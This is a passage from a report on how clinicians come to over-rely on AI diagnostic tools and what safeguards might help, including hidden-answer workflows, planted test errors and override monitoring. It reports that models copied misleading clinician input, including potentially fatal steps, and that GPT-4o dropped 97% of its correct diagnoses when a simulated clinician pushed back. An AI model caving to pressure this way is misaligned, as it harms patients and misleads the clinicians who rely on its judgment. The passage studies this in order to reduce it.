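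With expert input, the share of runs in which the model listed the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the model could copy the input. Misleading input lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points. The drop ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost none for one version of Gemini 3 Pro, so the risk depends heavily on the model.

Lopez and colleagues tested a filter that runs the model 20 times and keeps only recommendations that appear in more than half the runs. The models also repeated many of the harmful next steps. The table shows averages across all the models.

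| Worst potential harm of the step | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Lopez and colleagues describe the drop from 32.1% to 5.3% as an 83.5% reduction, but this exaggerates the benefit to a clinician who runs the model once and sees one answer, not the worst of 20. A step that appears in two of the 20 runs counts in full in the first column, but that clinician would see it only one time in ten. The filter also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps that experts had proposed.

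An easier safeguard is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. Researchers added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input for three models. GPT-5 without extended reasoning listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs on its own and 65.1% after misleading input. Adding the statement reversed this drop, and the models still benefited from expert input. The statement was less effective against the most dangerous advice, and GPT-5 still repeated many of the potentially fatal steps in at least some runs.

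Clinicians can't reliably test a model's answer by arguing with it. GPT-4o always gave up its wrong diagnosis when a simulated clinician argued for the correct one, but it also gave up 97% of its correct diagnoses when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with extended reasoning accepted only about a quarter of the valid corrections and about 6% of the invalid ones. Whether a model gives in therefore depends more on the model than on which diagnosis is correct. These models are older than the current ones, and the clinicians were simulated, so a hospital would have to repeat such tests on the system it uses.

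### A workflow that keeps both answers hidden

The simplest way to avoid both kinds of anchoring is to keep the clinician and the model from seeing each other's answers at first. *Diagnostic Teammate*, a web demonstration based on the trial by Everett and colleagues, separates the model's first analysis from the later comparison. In a clinic, the process could work like this:

1. The software sends the model the history, examination and test results, without the clinician's diagnosis or plan, and stores the answer out of sight.
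2. The clinician records a diagnosis and plan, which the software locks.
3. The software shows both answers and marks who suggested what.
4. The clinician checks each disagreement against the record or the patient, then makes a final decision.
5. If a disagreement could lead to serious harm and the clinician can't settle it, a second clinician reviews the case.

Software that withholds the clinician's answer from the model keeps the two assessments separate more reliably than an instruction does, since the model can't copy an answer it hasn't received. Everett and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that the system in the trial also failed to follow other instructions, leaving out the promised comparison of the two assessments in 10% of the cases where it answered second.

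Even in this workflow, the two answers aren't fully independent. As with the Spanish diagnostic assistant, the model works from answers to questions the clinician chose. The clinician also has to type a diagnosis before getting any help, and may enter a careless one if they know the model's answer will appear a moment later.

### Explanations

Explanations should help clinicians detect errors if wrong answers come with visibly bad reasons. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., *JAMA*, 2023) gave little support to this idea. In the experiment, 457 US hospital clinicians were asked to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or older. The explanations were coloured overlays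 that showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown without explanations and by 9.1 points when shown with them, but the gap between those two drops could be due to chance. The explanations were overlays that often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, but this didn't reliably alert the clinicians. Predictions from the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them.

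Image explanations also added little in a study described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*. The 35 neurosurgeons in the study read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the areas behind its prediction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

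Language models can give reasons in words, which might be easier to check than a coloured area. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers kept GPT-4's own errors instead of planting any.

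Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, with ranges that reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Format | Model's diagnosis right | Model's diagnosis wrong |
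|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists detect errors. Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses far less often when they saw the reasoning than when they saw the list, but those who saw only a diagnosis resisted wrong answers just as well. Errors in the reasoning also didn't seem to make radiologists less likely to accept a right diagnosis. They agreed with it 94% of the time when the reasoning contained an error and 91% when it didn't.

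More accurate advice may explain much of the 7.2-point gain. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't, which could account for up to about 5 of those points. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right. It had no significant advantage on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but those cases left less room for a difference.

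The result for lists is more surprising, because a list might be expected to make clinicians reconsider. The researchers suggest that seeing five named options makes clinicians feel that nothing is missing. However, the list's first choice was wrong more often than the diagnoses in the other formats, and the errors occurred on partly different cases, so the list's wrong answers may also have been more plausible.

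Studies of AI explanations sometimes omit the most important test, which is whether the explanations help clinicians notice errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so it can't answer that question. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a stricter method. In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the reasons for a suggested insulin dose with scrambled ones. If clinicians find scrambled reasons as persuasive as real ones, they aren't using the reasons to check the dose.

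Explanations also take time to read. In the radiology experiment, the step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, three times the length of the bare ones.

### Forced reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). About 200 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so the meal had fewer carbohydrates. Depending on the design, the AI's suggestion appeared only after they had made a choice, when they asked for it, or after a delay.

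These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation at once, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. If a hospital adopted such a design, clinicians might therefore dislike it and look for ways around it, and those who most need the help might benefit least.

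In a 2014 trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students strategies for countering bias in their own reasoning, such as deliberately looking for a second abnormality after finding the first. The training did not reduce diagnostic errors.

The two results are compatible. Buçinca and colleagues changed the software so that participants couldn't skip the extra step, while the students had to remember to use what they had learned. The students also worked without AI, so they had no suggestion to resist. Reflection helps only people who know enough to find the mistake. An online participant can work out which ingredient contains the most carbohydrate, but pausing won't help a student think of a disease they have never heard of.

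Forced reflection can also make people slower to accept correct advice. A fixed delay adds the same time to every case, whether or not the output is wrong. If a clinician sees 30 outputs a day, a 30-second wait adds 15 minutes. A hospital could limit the delay to high-risk decisions, such as starting a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

### Planted test errors

Airport security screeners rarely see a real weapon, so some scanners insert an image of one into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. After the screener raises the alarm or lets the bag through, the software reveals the test and records the result. Screeners get immediate feedback, see weapons more often than they otherwise would, and have their catch rate measured.

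A hospital could insert wrong AI suggestions into a clinician's queue in the same way. So far, mostly researchers have planted errors in medical AI's output, to measure over-reliance rather than reduce it over months of ordinary work. The closest routine practice in medicine may be the sets of difficult mammograms that UK breast screening readers regularly interpret as a test. These assess how well readers find cancers, but not necessarily how they respond when an AI is wrong.

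Planting errors in real patients' records is riskier than planting them in baggage scans. A patient can be harmed if the software fails to remove a false allergy or a clinician acts on it before the test ends. Testing clinicians on past cases in a separate test area avoids this risk, but clinicians who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual.

Frequent planted errors may also lead clinicians to reject correct suggestions more often, because they learn that the tool is often wrong. Airport screeners can resolve a false alarm by opening the bag, but wrongly overriding a clinical tool may lead to an unnecessary biopsy or a missed treatment. Hospitals that plant errors should therefore mix in correct suggestions and score clinicians' responses to those too.

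### Regular work without AI

Airline pilots can lose manual flying skills if the autopilot does most of the flying. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Hospitals could likewise schedule sessions without AI, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend for endoscopists.

No trial seems to have tested whether such sessions preserve clinicians' ability to catch a model's errors. The Polish endoscopists still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, yet their unaided detection rate fell, so switching the tool off some of the time may not be enough. Sessions that include feedback on what the clinician missed might work better.

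Doing some cases without AI to keep up clinicians' skills would harm some patients. In the colonoscopy trial by Wang and colleagues, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about nine percentage points. For every 100 colonoscopies a unit with similar results did without AI, it would find adenomas in about nine fewer patients. With still images and written cases, clinicians can practise without this harm by answering before they see the AI's output. Endoscopists could practise on recorded videos, although this wouldn't train them to steer the camera.

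### Second review of disagreements

Medicine has long used independent second opinions. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, with a further review if they disagree. Amoei and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI: an independent second clinician settles every disagreement between the first clinician and the model. They argue that always deferring to the clinician, or always to the model, would remove the benefit of having two opinions.

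In the analysis by Berger and colleagues, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right but rejected it only 47% of the time when it was wrong, which suggests that the gain could be small. If the AI were right in 60 of 100 disagreements and the first clinician in the other 40, a second person with those rates would reach the right answer in about 61 cases (42.6 plus 18.8). That is far better than always keeping the first clinician's answer, which would be right in 40 cases, but hardly better than always accepting the AI's, which would be right in 60.

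A specialist with access to the patient or more tests should do better than the people in those datasets. The review is therefore most useful when the second clinician brings new information. It can't catch shared errors, because they produce no disagreement, so a hospital must also review some cases in which everyone agreed. Amoei and colleagues suggest targeting rare, atypical or urgent cases and outputs with warning signs, such as unsupported citations or answers that change when the model runs again.

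### Monitoring override rates

Hospitals have long tracked how often doctors override drug alerts, and they can track overrides of AI advice in the same way. If clinicians used to override 6% of a tool's outputs and now override 3%, something has changed, but the override rate alone doesn't show whether the change is good or bad.

The share of outputs that clinicians override is the sum of the errors they catch and the right answers they spoil:

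override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f

At the rates in the earlier example of 10,000 patients (e = 8%, c = 50%, f = 2%), clinicians override 5.84% of the model's outputs. Two very different changes could lower that rate to 3.44%:

| | Clinicians become less careful | Model improves |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate (e) | 8% | 4% |
| Catch rate (c) | 20% | 50% |
| False override rate (f) | 2% | 1.5% |
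| Override rate | 3.44% | 3.44% |
| Final error rate (E) | 8.24% | 3.44% |

If a hospital set a target for overrides, clinicians would have a reason to change outputs, or leave them alone, regardless of their quality. Monitoring overrides is informative only when someone checks whether samples of the overridden and accepted outputs were right. Even then, monitoring only detects a problem, and no trial appears to have tested whether it makes clinicians better at catching a model's errors.

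### A monthly plan for one clinic

In a hypothetical clinic, ten clinicians hold 2,000 consultations a month, and a language model suggests the main diagnosis in each. The clinic uses the workflow that hides both answers at first. A hospital group could also run a paired-error audit before adopting the tool, but a single clinic has too few cases to do so. The plan assumes the same starting rates as the override example (e = 8%, c = 50%, f = 2%).

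| What the clinic measures each month | How | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The software counts final diagnoses that differ from the model's | 117 of 2,000 |
| Errors caught and right answers spoiled | A second clinician reviews all the overrides | 80 caught, 37 spoiled |
| Errors accepted | A second clinician reviews 100 random cases in which the final diagnosis matched the model's | About 4 |
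| Unassisted performance | Each clinician first diagnoses 12 past cases alone | Depends on the cases |
| Catch rate on planted errors | The clinicians then see advice on those 12 cases, four times wrong and eight times right | About 20 of 40 |

The reviewers should not know which diagnosis came from the model. If each review takes 5 minutes and each clinician spends 36 minutes on the past cases, the plan takes about 24 hours of clinicians' time a month, or 43 seconds per consultation. A smaller practice could share the reviews and test cases with neighbouring practices.

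Most monthly results would be too uncertain to act on. Four errors among 100 accepted outputs are compatible with a true error rate from 1.6% to 9.8%. A catch rate of 20 out of 40 has a confidence interval of 35% to 65%. With three months of data at the same rates, the intervals would narrow to about 2.5% to 7.3% for the error rate and 41% to 59% for the catch rate. The clinic would therefore look at the figures every month but change its routine only based on three months of results, unless it found an error that had caused or could soon cause serious harm.

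The clinic would decide in advance how to respond to each pattern:

- If the catch rate on planted errors falls but unassisted performance holds steady, clinicians have probably started to trust the model too much. The clinic shows them the errors they accepted and requires a short reason before they can abandon their first answer.
- If both fall, clinicians may be losing skill, so the clinic schedules more unaided cases with feedback.
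- If clinicians spoil more right answers than they catch errors, their review is making the model's output worse. The clinic looks for a common cause, such as one type of case in which they wrongly distrust the model, and asks for a second opinion before they override it there.
- If accepted errors rise after a software update, a named manager pauses the tool until the clinic has repeated the tests on the new version.

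The reviewers will miss some errors that the model and the first clinician also missed. So each month the clinic reopens the 100 accepted cases it sampled three months earlier and compares the diagnoses with later test results, hospital letters and return visits.
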